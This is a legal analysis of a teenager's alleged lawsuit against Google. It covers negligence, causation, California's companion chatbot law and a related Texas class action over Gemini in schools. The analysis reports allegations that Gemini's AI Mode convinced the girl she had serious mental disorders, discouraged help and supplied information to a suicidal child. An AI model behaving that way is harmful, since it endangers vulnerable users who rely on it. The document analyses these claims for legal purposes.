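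The same court restated this principle in August 2026 in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, where Justice Joshua Groban explained that the general duty applies to a defendant who created a risk or made the plaintiff's position worse. A court looks at the defendant's "entire conduct", without separating what it did from what it failed to do. This should help Emma's argument about the missing alert. If Gemini convinced her that she was severely ill and that suicide was her only way out, Google's failure to tell an adult was part of how it ran a dangerous service. But if she became suicidal for other reasons and Gemini merely failed to help, *Nally* gives Google a much better defence.

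Courts can still make exceptions to the general duty for whole categories of cases. They consider how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to it, and what burden a duty would impose on the defendant and the community. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-call feature, hit a family's car and killed their five-year-old daughter. The parents said Apple should have locked the feature for anyone driving. A California appeals court held that Apple owed them no duty, partly because the design led to the crash only through the driver's choice to use FaceTime while driving.

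Google could argue that Emma's decisions also came between AI Mode and her injury. The comparison is weak, though, because FaceTime did not encourage anyone to use it while driving, while Emma's family alleges that Gemini's replies shaped the decisions that put her in danger. A judge would probably find a duty if the complaint describes the chats accurately.

### Negligence without a defective product

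Until August, a plaintiff had some reason to hope that a general negligence claim would succeed even if the product had no defect. In *Gilead*, patients said an HIV drug had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. They conceded that the drug wasn't defective, but argued that its manufacturer, Gilead Sciences, had carelessly delayed a safer drug it had already invented. An appeals court let their negligence claim proceed in 2024.

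The California Supreme Court reversed that decision. It had "substantial doubt" that a drug company owes such a duty, since plaintiffs could avoid the established tests for a defect by calling the manufacturer unreasonable. It left open whether a negligence claim against a manufacturer always requires a defect, but held that even if a broader duty exists, it does not cover decisions about an unapproved drug. When Gilead stopped developing the newer drug, it had compared the two in a 14-day trial with 30 people, and nobody could reliably tell from that trial which was safer. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers* also stresses that the reasoning depends heavily on these facts.

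The decision makes the general negligence claim a less reliable fallback for Emma's family. If AI Mode is a product and the jury finds nothing wrong with its design or warnings, Google can use *Gilead* to argue that the general negligence claim must fail too. If AI Mode isn't a product, *Gilead* matters less, because the court was discussing manufacturers and defective products law. Google may therefore have to choose between relying on *Gilead* and arguing that AI Mode isn't a product.

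The family also has an answer if AI Mode is a product. A drug company doesn't normally see what happens each time a patient takes a pill, but Google ran all of Emma's conversations on its own systems. Its choices about supervising a live service differ from a decision to delay a new drug. The words "or operation" on Kaley's verdict form cover such choices.

### Reasonable care in running AI Mode

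To show a breach of the duty, the family must identify something a careful company would have done that Google did not. The allegedly rushed release is one possibility, but the general claim also covers the three months after it. Google could have checked how Gemini handled long conversations with pupils, treated thousands of messages a month from one child as a warning sign, or kept AI Mode off school accounts until it had evidence that the feature was safe.

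Evidence of competitors' safeguards could help show negligence. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that alerted parents when it detected signs of acute distress. KQED reports that Anthropic had also adjusted its mental health safeguards. Common practice does not settle what counts as reasonable care, but Google would have difficulty calling an alert impractical if a competitor already offered it. Google could respond that the ChatGPT alerts depended on a parent linking accounts, and that a school account needs a different system. Google's own later improvements are less useful as evidence because California does not let plaintiffs use such changes to prove negligence.

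### How Kaley proved causation

California law required Kaley to prove that social media was a "substantial factor" in causing her illness, meaning that it contributed more than trivially. It did not have to be the only cause, or even the main one. Conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Kuhl told the jurors that a company could not avoid responsibility just because something else was also a substantial factor, according to MLex.

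The companies had substantial evidence to dispute causation. Sonia Krishna, a psychiatrist who testified for the defence, had interviewed Kaley for three hours and read more than 200 medical records. Luciano-Adams reports that she blamed Kaley's problems on genetics, family conflict, bullying and learning disorders diagnosed in kindergarten. She thought Kaley had used social media heavily to cope with an underlying illness and would have had the same problems without social media. A therapist who had treated Kaley for years testified that she never concluded the apps were the root cause, according to Daily Journal's *Therapist says social media not primary cause of teen's mental health issues* (2026).

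Fortune (2026) reported Kaley's testimony that she had not had the feelings associated with her body dysmorphia before she used social media. *Meta Atty Gets Pushback From Therapist In Social Media Trial* (Clough, 2026) reports that her expert rejected the suggestion that her parents' alleged abuse and neglect might explain her illness. Under cross-examination, Krishna admitted that she had no specialist training in addiction.

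The jurors did not have to explain which evidence persuaded them. They could have accepted much of what Krishna said about Kaley's childhood and still found that the apps made her problems worse. Before the trial, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, argued that it could not be liable because Kaley's problems began before she used its app. In a November 2025 order, Kuhl replied that a jury must decide whether later use "contributed to or increased such harms" (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025).

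### Rival explanations for Emma's crisis

Emma's history is simpler than Kaley's. Her parents say she had no mental illness before December 2025, and that her crisis began in the month she started using AI Mode heavily. Her lawyers would have to account for a few months of her life, compared with about 14 years of Kaley's.

But a lack of recorded illness does not prove that Emma was well. Depression often begins in early adolescence, and children can hide it from parents and teachers. It is also unclear whether her mood or her chatbot use changed first that December. A child who already felt low might have turned to Gemini because it was always available, which is the pattern Krishna described. The evidence could point to several explanations:

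| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Effect on Emma's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini started the crisis | Early chats cover ordinary subjects, Gemini raises mental disorders before Emma does, and her mood then falls | Strong evidence of causation |
| Distress drove the use | Messages, sleep or schoolwork show a decline before the heavy use | Google wins only if Gemini made nothing worse |
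| Another event caused both | Bullying, a loss or other online material appears around December | Google wins only if Gemini made nothing worse |
| Distress and use fed each other | Mild unhappiness comes first and deepens after long sessions | Google is liable for the worsening |

The fourth explanation seems the most plausible given the little that is public, and it would be enough for Emma to win on causation. Her message that she had felt happy three months earlier supports her parents' account of the timing. However, she wrote it after Gemini had allegedly convinced her that she was ill, and a depressed person's memory of when things changed may be unreliable.

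The full chat logs would be much better evidence than Kaley had. They would show, with dates, whether Emma described symptoms and Gemini repeated them, or Gemini turned ordinary unhappiness into a diagnosis. They might also show her rejecting advice to get help. In Kaley's case, Section 230 required the jury to separate the effects of the platforms' features from those of other people's posts. Emma's experts would need to do much less of this if Gemini's replies count as Google's own words.

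### What experts could add

Emma would need an expert to testify that a chatbot can cause this sort of crisis in a teenager. The research is young, but California does not require a published study that reaches the same conclusion as the expert. Kuhl explained this rule in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), when she decided which scientists could testify in the coordinated lawsuits. She relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a railway worker died of lymphoma after years of exposure to diesel exhaust. No study directly linked the exhaust to his type of cancer, but an appeals court held that experts could reasonably infer the link from other evidence.

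The same ruling discusses *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), in which the courts excluded an expert's opinion that a diabetes drug caused heart failure. He had relied on one study, which warned that its result might be a false positive, and ignored others that found no link. Emma's expert would run a similar risk by relying only on KORA's tests, which did not measure harm to children. If Emma's case stays in federal court, the judge will apply a separate federal rule and may examine the expert's reasoning more closely.

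A child psychiatrist could then assess Emma herself. The notes from her emergency evaluation in March may be the most valuable medical record, because the doctors wrote them before anyone had sued. The psychiatrist could compare them with her grades, attendance, messages to friends and the times she used the laptop at night. If her sleep collapsed only after the long sessions began, that would suggest one way the chats harmed her. An improvement after she stopped using Gemini would also help, but she started weekly therapy at about the same time, so it would be hard to know which caused the improvement.

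If Google still has the version of Gemini that Emma used, an AI expert could give it her early messages many times and see how often it suggests a serious disorder. Running the same messages through the previous model would show whether Gemini 3 Flash was worse. These tests would be good evidence of how Gemini tended to behave, but not of how its replies affected Emma.

Google's lawyers would also look for other causes. In April 2026 Kuhl allowed the defence in another social media case to present evidence of alternative causes such as sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Emma's family would probably face intrusive questions about her friendships, health and home life, even if there were no other causes to find.

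### Emma's choices and the school's mistakes

Google may argue that Emma chose to keep chatting, hid her distress and hurt herself deliberately. A California court would judge her conduct by the standard of a reasonably careful child of her age, intelligence and experience. If she was at fault, her damages would be reduced, but the claim could continue.

A deliberate act can sometimes break the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that a careless defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person understood the act and could have controlled the impulse, but can be liable if its carelessness left the person unable to resist. Emma's question about how to stop her "addiction" is some evidence that she had lost control of her chatbot use, though it is weaker evidence that she could not control an impulse to harm herself. This rule does not affect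 much of her claim, because her alleged depression and fear came before the night her parents intervened.

The school's conduct would break the chain of causation only if it was so unusual that Google could not reasonably have expected it. Google sells Chromebooks for schools to give to pupils, and schools often make mistakes with software. The misdirected alerts are a bigger problem for Emma's case. According to EdTech Law Center, the former counsellor who received the March alert had already left when Emma began using AI Mode heavily, so any earlier alerts may have gone to the same person. There is no public evidence of earlier alerts. If they exist, a jury could assign some of the fault to the school, but it would probably not excuse Google entirely.

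### Direct victims and bystanders

The rules for negligent infliction of emotional distress depend on whether the defendant harmed the plaintiff directly or the plaintiff saw someone else get hurt. Emma would sue as a direct victim. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), doctors wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis and advised her to tell her husband to get tested too. The marriage broke down. The California Supreme Court let the husband sue because the doctors' mistake was directed at him as well as his wife.

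Emma similarly alleges that Gemini persuaded her she had serious disorders. But Gemini was not her doctor, and the court later stressed in *Burgess v. Superior Court* (1992) that a direct victim must show a duty that the defendant took on, that the law imposes, or that arises from their relationship. Emma's claim would therefore probably fail unless Google owed her the general duty of care.

Her mother would be a bystander. Under *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), a bystander can recover only if she is a close relative of the victim, is present when the injury happens and aware of it, and suffers serious distress. Maria Thing lost because she reached the scene after a car had hit her son.

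Emma's mother was away from home when she watched the note appear, but her absence might not matter. In *Ko v. Maxim Healthcare Services* (2020), a California appeals court allowed a claim by parents who saw a carer abuse their disabled son on a live video feed. In *Downey v. City of Riverside* (2024), a mother was on the phone with her daughter when she heard the daughter's car crash. The California Supreme Court held that the mother did not need to know at the time how the defendants had contributed to the crash. So Emma's mother would not have needed to know about Gemini that evening.

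Her claim is difficult because she saw the result of the alleged injury rather than the injury itself. The harm had built up over months of chats that she never saw, and her husband stopped Emma from acting on the note. A court would have to extend the rule to compensate a parent for watching a child prepare for a suicide attempt that didn't happen.

### Damages for someone who survived

If Emma wins, she can recover the cost of her emergency evaluation, therapy and any future treatment she needs, though her parents may formally claim the bills they paid while she is a minor. She could also recover lost future earnings if doctors expect lasting illness. She can recover damages for past and future suffering, and California sets no general limit on these in cases like hers. Her parents cannot claim for damage to their relationship with her, because California does not allow that claim when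 an injured child survives.

An existing vulnerability would not necessarily reduce the award. A defendant must pay for the full harm it causes, even if a less fragile person would have suffered less. But if Emma was already ill, Google would owe damages only for making her illness worse, and the experts would have to estimate how much worse.

Kaley's $3 million in compensation is a poor guide to what Emma might receive. Kaley blamed the platforms for problems that developed over most of her childhood, while Emma's alleged injury developed in about three months but brought her close to death. Any award would depend heavily on Emma's health by the time of a trial, because a good recovery would reduce the damages for future treatment and suffering.

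## California's companion chatbot law

The last of the eight claims relies on SB 243, a California chatbot law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. The family's lawyers cite section 22601 of the state's Business and Professions Code, but that section contains only definitions. The family must show that AI Mode is a companion chatbot, that Google violated one of the duties in the later sections, and that the violation injured Emma.

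### Whether AI Mode fits the definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with "a natural language interface" that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Under the bill, ways of meeting those needs include showing human-like features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

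AI Mode probably meets the first two parts. People type to it in ordinary English, and it answers in full sentences that depend on what they have already said.

The dispute will mostly be about whether AI Mode is capable of meeting a user's social needs. Google can argue that AI Mode is a search tool, that it never marketed the feature as a friend, and that the law is about companions. But the statute's test is what a system is "capable of", regardless of what its maker built it for. One of Emma's messages, which EdTech Law Center quotes, helps both sides. She asked how to stop "asking ai random questions", which sounds like search, and "yappi[n]g with ai", which sounds like companionship.

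Some lawyers read the law broadly. Crowell's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, written before the bill passed, warned that it could cover a business assistant or a school "study buddy" that people can also use socially. The law firm Bass Berry thinks the law covers systems "designed for or capable of" emotional interaction but not utility bots. Google would call AI Mode a utility bot.

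The family also has some support from the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 1119* (2026), its July 2026 analysis of a later bill with the same definition, that "general purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots". It reasoned that many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, remember earlier chats and flatter their users. This support is far from decisive, because courts give limited weight to what a committee wrote after a law had passed, and a search feature may behave differently from the Gemini app even when both run on the same model.

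Memory could be a particular problem for Emma's claim because her school account may not have saved her history. If AI Mode began each conversation knowing nothing about her, Google can argue that the chatbot could not sustain a relationship. Her lawyers can respond that California courts usually read "including" as introducing examples, so a chatbot might meet social needs without remembering anyone. They can also point to the later bill, now law, which requires companies to turn off long-term memory by default for children but still treats the product as a companion chatbot. A single conversation that Emma kept reopening might also count as a relationship, which is another reason the full logs matter.

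### The exclusions

SB 243 has three exclusions. Two are narrow and do not cover AI Mode on a Chromebook. One is for video-game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm, and the other is for stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain relationships nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

Google would rely on the third, for a bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service, technical assistance, internal research, or "productivity and analysis related to source information". The last phrase fits much of what AI Mode does, since it finds and summarises web pages. But the bot must be used "only" for such purposes, and Emma allegedly used AI Mode to talk about depression and plan a funeral. Google let those conversations continue.

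Google could reply that "used only" must refer to the purpose for which a company offers the bot. Otherwise, an airline's help bot could count as a companion chatbot because one customer confided in it. That reading makes sense for a bot with one narrow purpose, but it fits AI Mode less well because AI Mode answers questions about almost anything.

The family can also argue from the list of exclusions that the law's definition covers more than products built for companionship. Otherwise, legislators would hardly have needed to exclude customer-service bots and smart speakers. They did not exclude search engines, although AI Mode was already available across the United States when they passed the bill. Google can answer that legislators often add exclusions just to be safe.

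*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were pressing states to exempt some of their key products from chatbot rules. If Google asked California to exempt AI search, that would suggest it saw a risk, though lobbying does not change what a statute means.

The law's text seems to favour the family slightly, but the ordinary meaning of "companion" favours Google. The claim might survive a motion to dismiss because whether AI Mode meets the definition depends on how it behaved with Emma. As of early December 2026, no court was publicly known to have decided how broadly the definition applies.

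### Duties towards every user

A company may not let its companion chatbot engage with users unless the company "maintains a protocol" for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The company must also publish details of the protocol online.

Google says AI Mode has safeguards, and outside tests found that it usually gave a crisis referral. The legal question is whether a company must only have a protocol or must have one that works. Google can point out that the statute requires a company to maintain a protocol, not to block every harmful reply. The family can answer that a protocol "for preventing" such content must do more than add a hotline number to it. If Gemini repeatedly gave a suicidal child the information the complaint describes, Google would have trouble calling that an isolated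 failure.

Section 22604 requires a simpler notice, telling users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". The notice must appear wherever people use the chatbot, including in a browser. If Google believed that the law did not cover AI Mode, it probably did not display the notice. The violation would then be easy to prove, but the family would still have to show that the missing notice caused the injury, the same problem it faces in its failure-to-warn claims.

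SB 243 also requires a chatbot to identify itself as artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. This requirement is unlikely to help Emma, who called Gemini "ai".

### What Google knew about Emma's age

The law gives the company additional duties toward a user it "knows is a minor". The company must tell the child that she is talking to AI and take reasonable measures against sexual content. It must also remind her to take a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation.

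The break reminder requirement fits Emma's case best, because her sessions allegedly ran late into the night. Her lawyers would need the times of her messages to show that a session lasted three hours. The statute does not specify how long a pause must be to end a "continuing" interaction, so it is unclear whether the three hours start over when a child stops for dinner and comes back.

Google had better information about Emma's age than it has about the ages of most search users. Its controls for schools distinguish pupils under 18 from older users, and Common Sense Media refers to "under-18 school accounts". If Emma's account was labeled under 18, Google will struggle to argue that it did not know she was a minor. It could argue that the label was a default that the school never checked, or that the part of Google running AI Mode did not receive it. The second argument would be difficult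 to make, because what one department knows normally counts as the company's knowledge, even if other departments were not told.

Emma also wrote "i am a teen" in one of the messages her lawyers quote. That is weaker evidence because some teenagers are 18 or 19, and because a court would have to decide whether telling a chatbot something counts as telling the company.

A 2026 bill, SB 300, proposed replacing "knows" with "actual knowledge", a change the Senate Judiciary Committee described as expanding the law's protections. That description is puzzling because the two phrases usually mean much the same thing, but it suggests that the knowledge threshold was not clear to everyone.

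### Adam's Law

California amended the statute before Emma's family sued. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

Parts of GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) read like a response to Emma's allegations. Companies that let children use companion chatbots will have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from trying to diagnose a child's mental health, discouraging the child from confiding in a suitable adult, or encouraging the child to hide their use. By default, children will be limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. If a company learns that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable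 and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

When a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law requires the company either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents, but the crisis line alone would meet this requirement. A child in Emma's position, with a school account that her parents had not linked to their own, might therefore get only the crisis line.

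These child-safety duties start on July 1, 2027, so Emma cannot sue over them. Google may use them against her by arguing that California would not have needed to ban amateur diagnosis in 2026 if SB 243 had already banned it.

SB 1119 could also hurt the family's case because it deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the break reminder. The bill gives no separate date for the deletion, which presumably takes effect on January 1, 2027, while Emma's case is still pending. In California, repealing a right that exists only by statute can end pending claims based on it. In *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), a school board lost its power to dismiss a teacher over a marijuana conviction because the law changed before the case was over.

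The family can argue that legislators were replacing these duties with stricter ones and did not intend to excuse earlier violations. SB 1119 does not change the right to sue in section 22605. That seems the better reading of legislators' intent, but the six-month gap between the old duties and the new ones weakens the argument. The suicide protocol and the notice about minors remain in the law, so the claim would not depend entirely on winning this point.

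### The starting date

The main duties took effect on January 1, 2026, so the claim covers at most the 76 days up to March 17, when Emma's parents intervened. The family has to show that a violation after January 1 caused some injury, but it does not have to show that Emma was well on that date. Google would argue that her heavy use in December had already caused her injuries. The account given by the family's lawyers helps the family because it dates her growing belief that she was ill to January and February.

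The statute regulates companies that make a companion chatbot available to "a user in the state", but this definition does not settle whether the law protects a girl in North Carolina.

### Counting violations

A person injured by a violation can ask for a court order against the company, legal fees, and damages equal to the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Skadden's client note *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) called these damages "potentially steep".

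The amount of damages depends on what counts as one violation, which the statute does not define. Suppose a jury put Emma's actual damages under this claim at $50,000, and she sent 5,000 messages between January 1 and March 17. Both figures are invented.

| What counts as one violation | Number | At $1,000 each | Emma would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's failure towards one child | 1 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
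| Each day without a proper protocol | 76 | $76,000 | $76,000 |
| Each message that Gemini answered | 5,000 | $5 million | $5 million |

The law's wording gives the family some basis for counting many violations. It bars a company from letting its chatbot engage "with users" unless the company has a protocol, and each reply could be a separate engagement. For the break reminder, the natural unit is each reminder Google failed to show, which would produce a much smaller number.

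Google would probably cite *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill Corp.)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sellers. The California Supreme Court counted violations by the number of customers misled rather than the number of false statements made. Under that approach, Emma might have suffered only one violation. But the case involved penalties sought by the state under different laws, so a judge could find that it doesn't apply here. A June 2026 draft of SB 1119 set penalties "per negligent violation, per child", which shows that legislators can write a clearer formula.

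A multimillion-dollar award for one child's messages looks unlikely unless the actual harm was very large. The right to recover legal fees may be worth more. In most American lawsuits, each side pays its own lawyers even if it wins, but under this statute Google could have to pay Emma's lawyers if she wins.

Violating SB 243 could also strengthen the negligence claims. California presumes negligence when breaking a safety law injures someone the law was meant to protect, and the injury is the kind it was meant to prevent. SB 243 leaves a company's other legal duties in place, so complying with it would not by itself defeat the negligence claims.

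### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

A second California law, AB 316, bars a defense that Google might otherwise raise. Under the law, now California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), released when Newsom signed the bill, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

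So Google could not escape liability by arguing that Gemini generated the words on its own and that nobody at the company told it to discuss suicide. The family would still have to prove a defect, carelessness or another legal wrong. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban on this defense "narrow but targeted".

AB 316 leaves Google its other defences. Google can offer evidence that something else caused Emma's illness, or that it could not have foreseen the danger. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the law also allows evidence of other people's share of the fault, which would include the school's for its misconfigured alerts. Google can still argue that Gemini's replies are not a product.

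The line between foreseeability and autonomy could be hard to draw. An engineer might testify that nobody could have predicted a particular reply, which is allowed as evidence about foreseeability. But Google's lawyers would be forbidden from using that testimony to argue that the machine was to blame and the company was not. A judge could instruct the jury on how to use the testimony.

AB 316 took effect on the same day as SB 243. Google might say that AB 316 cannot apply to chats from December 2025, while the family would say that it governs what a defendant can argue in a lawsuit filed after the law took effect. This disagreement may not matter much, since Google has not publicly blamed Gemini's autonomy for what happened to Emma.

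### The PolyBuzz suit

Another family sued Google under California's chatbot law in the first week of December 2026. Barmann's *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured* (2026) reports that Nadeze Connelly filed the case in Los Angeles over PolyBuzz, an app with more than ten million AI characters. Her nine-year-old daughter allegedly found it through a YouTube ad and downloaded it from Google's app store, which rated it for users 17 and over. A character then posed as a classmate and described having sex with her. Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026) also reports that the suit relies on the new law. The other defendant is the app's maker, Cloud Whale Interactive Technology.

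PolyBuzz is clearly a companion chatbot, so the court in that case may never have to interpret the definition of "companion chatbot", the one that matters most to Emma. The harder question there is whether Google is an "operator", which SB 243 defines as a company that makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. A judge may have to decide whether advertising an app and offering it for download is enough. Google runs AI Mode itself, so its role in Emma's case is much clearer if AI Mode is a companion chatbot.

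Both cases involve what a company knows about a child's age. According to the suit, Connelly's daughter indicated in an early chat that she was under 13, and her YouTube account was associated with a child of that age. If the court decides that either fact gave a company knowledge of her age, Emma's lawyers could make the same argument about Emma's school account and messages.

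## The Texas class action and the question of who controls AI in schools

On December 1, 2026, parents from eight states asked a federal court in Marshall, Texas, to make Google take Gemini out of its school products. The EdTech Law Center, which represents Emma, is one of the four firms representing the parents. They aren't asking for money, and their case doesn't centre on one child's crisis, but both lawsuits raise the question of whether Google or the school controlled the AI on a pupil's laptop. If the school controlled it, Google has a better argument that the school was responsible for what happened to Emma.

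### The parents' claims

*Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest published account of the complaint. Eight parents are suing for themselves and 11 children, who live in California, Georgia, Illinois, Indiana, New York, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Texas. The suit names Google, Alphabet and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as defendants. It is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a larger group. That group is millions of American families, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026).

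Faisal lists ten claims. Several match Emma's: defective design, failure to warn, negligence and breach of California's companion chatbot law. The parents add invasion of privacy and, for Texas pupils only, deceptive trade practices. They also sue under Section 1983, a civil-rights law that allows suits against people who violate constitutional rights while using government power. In their Chromebook suit, M.C.'s parents made a similar argument about Google's ties to public schools.

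The parents mainly want a court order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). If the judge won't order that, they list 11 alternatives, including keeping Gemini off until a parent gives verifiable consent and giving schools a switch for the AI features in Search. Emma's lawyers could propose the same switch to a jury as a safer design.

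### An order instead of damages

Emma has to prove that Google injured her, and a jury would then decide what the injury is worth. The Texas parents have to show that their children face future harm, but they don't have to trace one child's illness to particular chats. A judge would probably decide their case alone, because federal juries generally decide claims for money, not requests for court orders.

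Police officers stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light and choked him until he passed out. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court said he could sue for damages but couldn't get an order against the chokehold, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. The Texas parents have a stronger case for an order than Lyons did if their children still encounter Google's AI in class.

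Google can still dispute whether that legally harms them. KQED's *Berkeley Parent Joins Class Action Lawsuit Against Google Classroom AI* (2026) quotes a Berkeley parent in the case who complained of "a nearly omniscient tool that does their work for them". Courts have been reluctant to treat lost learning as an injury. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a young man had finished high school reading at a fifth-grade level. A California appeals court rejected his negligence claim, partly because it saw no workable standard for good teaching. He sued a school district rather than a software company, but the Texas parents would face much the same problem of proof.

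For a permanent order, they would also have to meet the test in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). They must show that money could not repair the harm, that the order would spare them more hardship than it would cause Google, and that it would not damage the public interest. A judge is much more likely to order a switch than a total ban, because a switch would let each school choose, while a ban would take Gemini away from schools that want it.

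The constitutional claim looks weak. Parents have a right to direct their children's upbringing, but it seldom overrides how a public school is run. In *Littlefield v. Forney Independent School District* (2001), the federal appeals court that covers Texas upheld a mandatory uniform policy against parents who relied on that right. The Texas parents can argue that they object to a company's decision, not a school's, but stressing that Google acted on its own makes it harder to show that Google was using government power.

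A win in Texas wouldn't pay Emma anything, but it might help her case. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court let a shareholder suing for damages use an earlier finding that the company had misled its shareholders. A judge had made that finding in a regulator's separate suit for a court order. Emma could try the same if the Texas judge found Gemini's design defective, provided the finding covered the version she used. A finding for Google might count against her if the court approves a class that includes her.

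### What schools could switch off in early 2026

Google responded to the Texas suit by saying that it gives schools "control over the technology in their classrooms". If schools had that control over AI Mode while Emma was using it, a jury could put much of the blame on hers. Google's own documentation suggests they didn't:

| Control | What it did | Effect on AI Mode at google.com |
|---|---|---|
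| Gemini app switch | Blocked the separate chatbot | None |
| Search and Assistant switch | Stopped Search from using or saving account information | Pupils could apparently still open AI Mode |
| Under-18 label | Blocked Search Labs and restricted other services | Unclear |
| Chrome browser policies | Removed AI Mode from the address bar and new-tab page | None |
| Network filter | Blocked chosen web addresses | Could block AI Mode, but might disrupt ordinary searches |

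In March 2026 Google told administrators that turning off the Gemini app had "no effect on other AI features" in Workspace, its package of email, documents and classroom tools. Pupils could still see AI Overviews with the Search and Assistant switch off, which Google compared to using Search while signed out. In an April help page on AI Mode, Google mentioned only one consequence of turning the service off, the loss of search history, which implies that AI Mode itself still worked.

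Turning that service off may even have removed a protection, because Search would no longer use information from the pupil's account, presumably including the label marking her as under 18. If Emma's school chose this setting, Google could more easily argue that it didn't know a child was using AI Mode. The school's setting does not appear in any published account of the case.

The browser policies were narrower still. Google's December 2025 release notes described them as a way to turn off new AI Mode shortcuts in Chrome on Mac and Windows, and did not mention Chromebooks. *Removing completely the Use AI mode from Google search widget* (YakovVoloch, 2026) reports that a user who tried the policies in January found that AI Mode stayed on the google.com page. A community manager replied that the policies were working as intended for the browser. In *Feature Request*, a school administrator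 writes that Google's support staff confirmed in a long chat that schools had no setting to restrict AI Mode.

### Whether Google meant pupils to have AI Mode

Google's help pages are unclear on this. The April page set no general minimum age for AI Mode. It limited some features, such as image generation, to adults, but included instructions for managing the settings on supervised children's accounts, so Google evidently expected some children to use AI Mode. The Next Web reports that Google opened AI Mode to education accounts at launch.

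Other Google pages suggested that pupils could not use AI Mode. Google's *“AI Mode” in Search Labs* excluded school accounts, but it covered only an experimental version. In its March guidance on age limits, Google told administrators that under-18 accounts could not use services without their own on/off control. AI Mode had no such control, so a careful administrator might have concluded that pupils couldn't open it. Google could answer that AI Mode was a feature of Search, not a separate service.

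Google most likely opened AI Mode to nearly everyone and treated students as ordinary Search users. If so, Emma had access because of Google's decision, not because her school made a mistake.

According to the March guidance, schools could turn on the Gemini app for under-18s with some features restricted. That conflicts with the Associated Press report that Google limited the app to students 18 or over until August 2026. If the guidance was accurate, the family can't argue that Google kept all younger students off the app while letting them use AI Mode.

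An older version of a guide for parents, from February 2025, may help the family more. In it, before AI Mode launched, Google told parents that Gemini was "currently disabled for users under 18 years of age". If Google was still giving parents that version in December, it could have badly misled them about what a school laptop could do.

### How Los Angeles blocked the AI features

Los Angeles Unified, a district with half a million students, has nevertheless blocked both features on pupils' devices. Its chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, told a school board committee that the district had disabled AI Mode at the start of the school year. It disabled AI Overviews in November. Parents raised the issue at a committee meeting on a Friday, and the summaries were gone by Monday, according to Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026), in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles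 blocks AI*. The district called this a temporary suspension and did not explain its method, but the reporters thought it had probably used another company's tool.

That would reconcile the district's account with that of the administrators who told the New York Times that they couldn't turn off AI Mode or AI Overviews. They were complaining that Google gave them no setting for this, and Los Angeles probably used a filter instead. Google's statement about control is also consistent with this, but only because it is so general. The company mentioned managing access, setting "digital curfews" and combating distractions, none of which amounts to keeping Search while removing its AI.

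Google could use the Los Angeles example to argue that Emma's school should have installed a filter. But the Los Angeles district blocked AI Mode about five months after Emma's crisis and did not remove AI Overviews until November. The reply to *Feature Request* had also warned that network blocks might interfere with normal searches. It would be harsh to call a school careless for failing to find a workaround that Google did not offer.

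The example probably helps Emma more than Google. If a school district can remove the AI features and keep the search engine, Google will struggle to persuade a jury that it could not have done the same. Google might reply that hiding an AI answer on a screen is easier than rebuilding Search without one, but hiding AI Mode might have been enough to protect Emma.

Google has a stronger case about the school's other decisions. Emma's sessions allegedly ran late into the night, and a laptop curfew could have shortened them if schools had that control at the time. The school also left its crisis alerts going to someone who no longer worked there. A jury could assign the school a share of the fault for either failure, but neither is likely to break the causal chain and excuse Google entirely. The rule about warnings passed through an intermediary also does not cover a switch that the school never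 had.

### Google's November 2026 policy

On November 3, Google announced an all-or-nothing switch that covers Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Search. A school that restores Search must accept the AI features in it. The new "off" setting reversed at least one recent decision, because in August Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* had described Gemini in Classroom as on by default for all ages.

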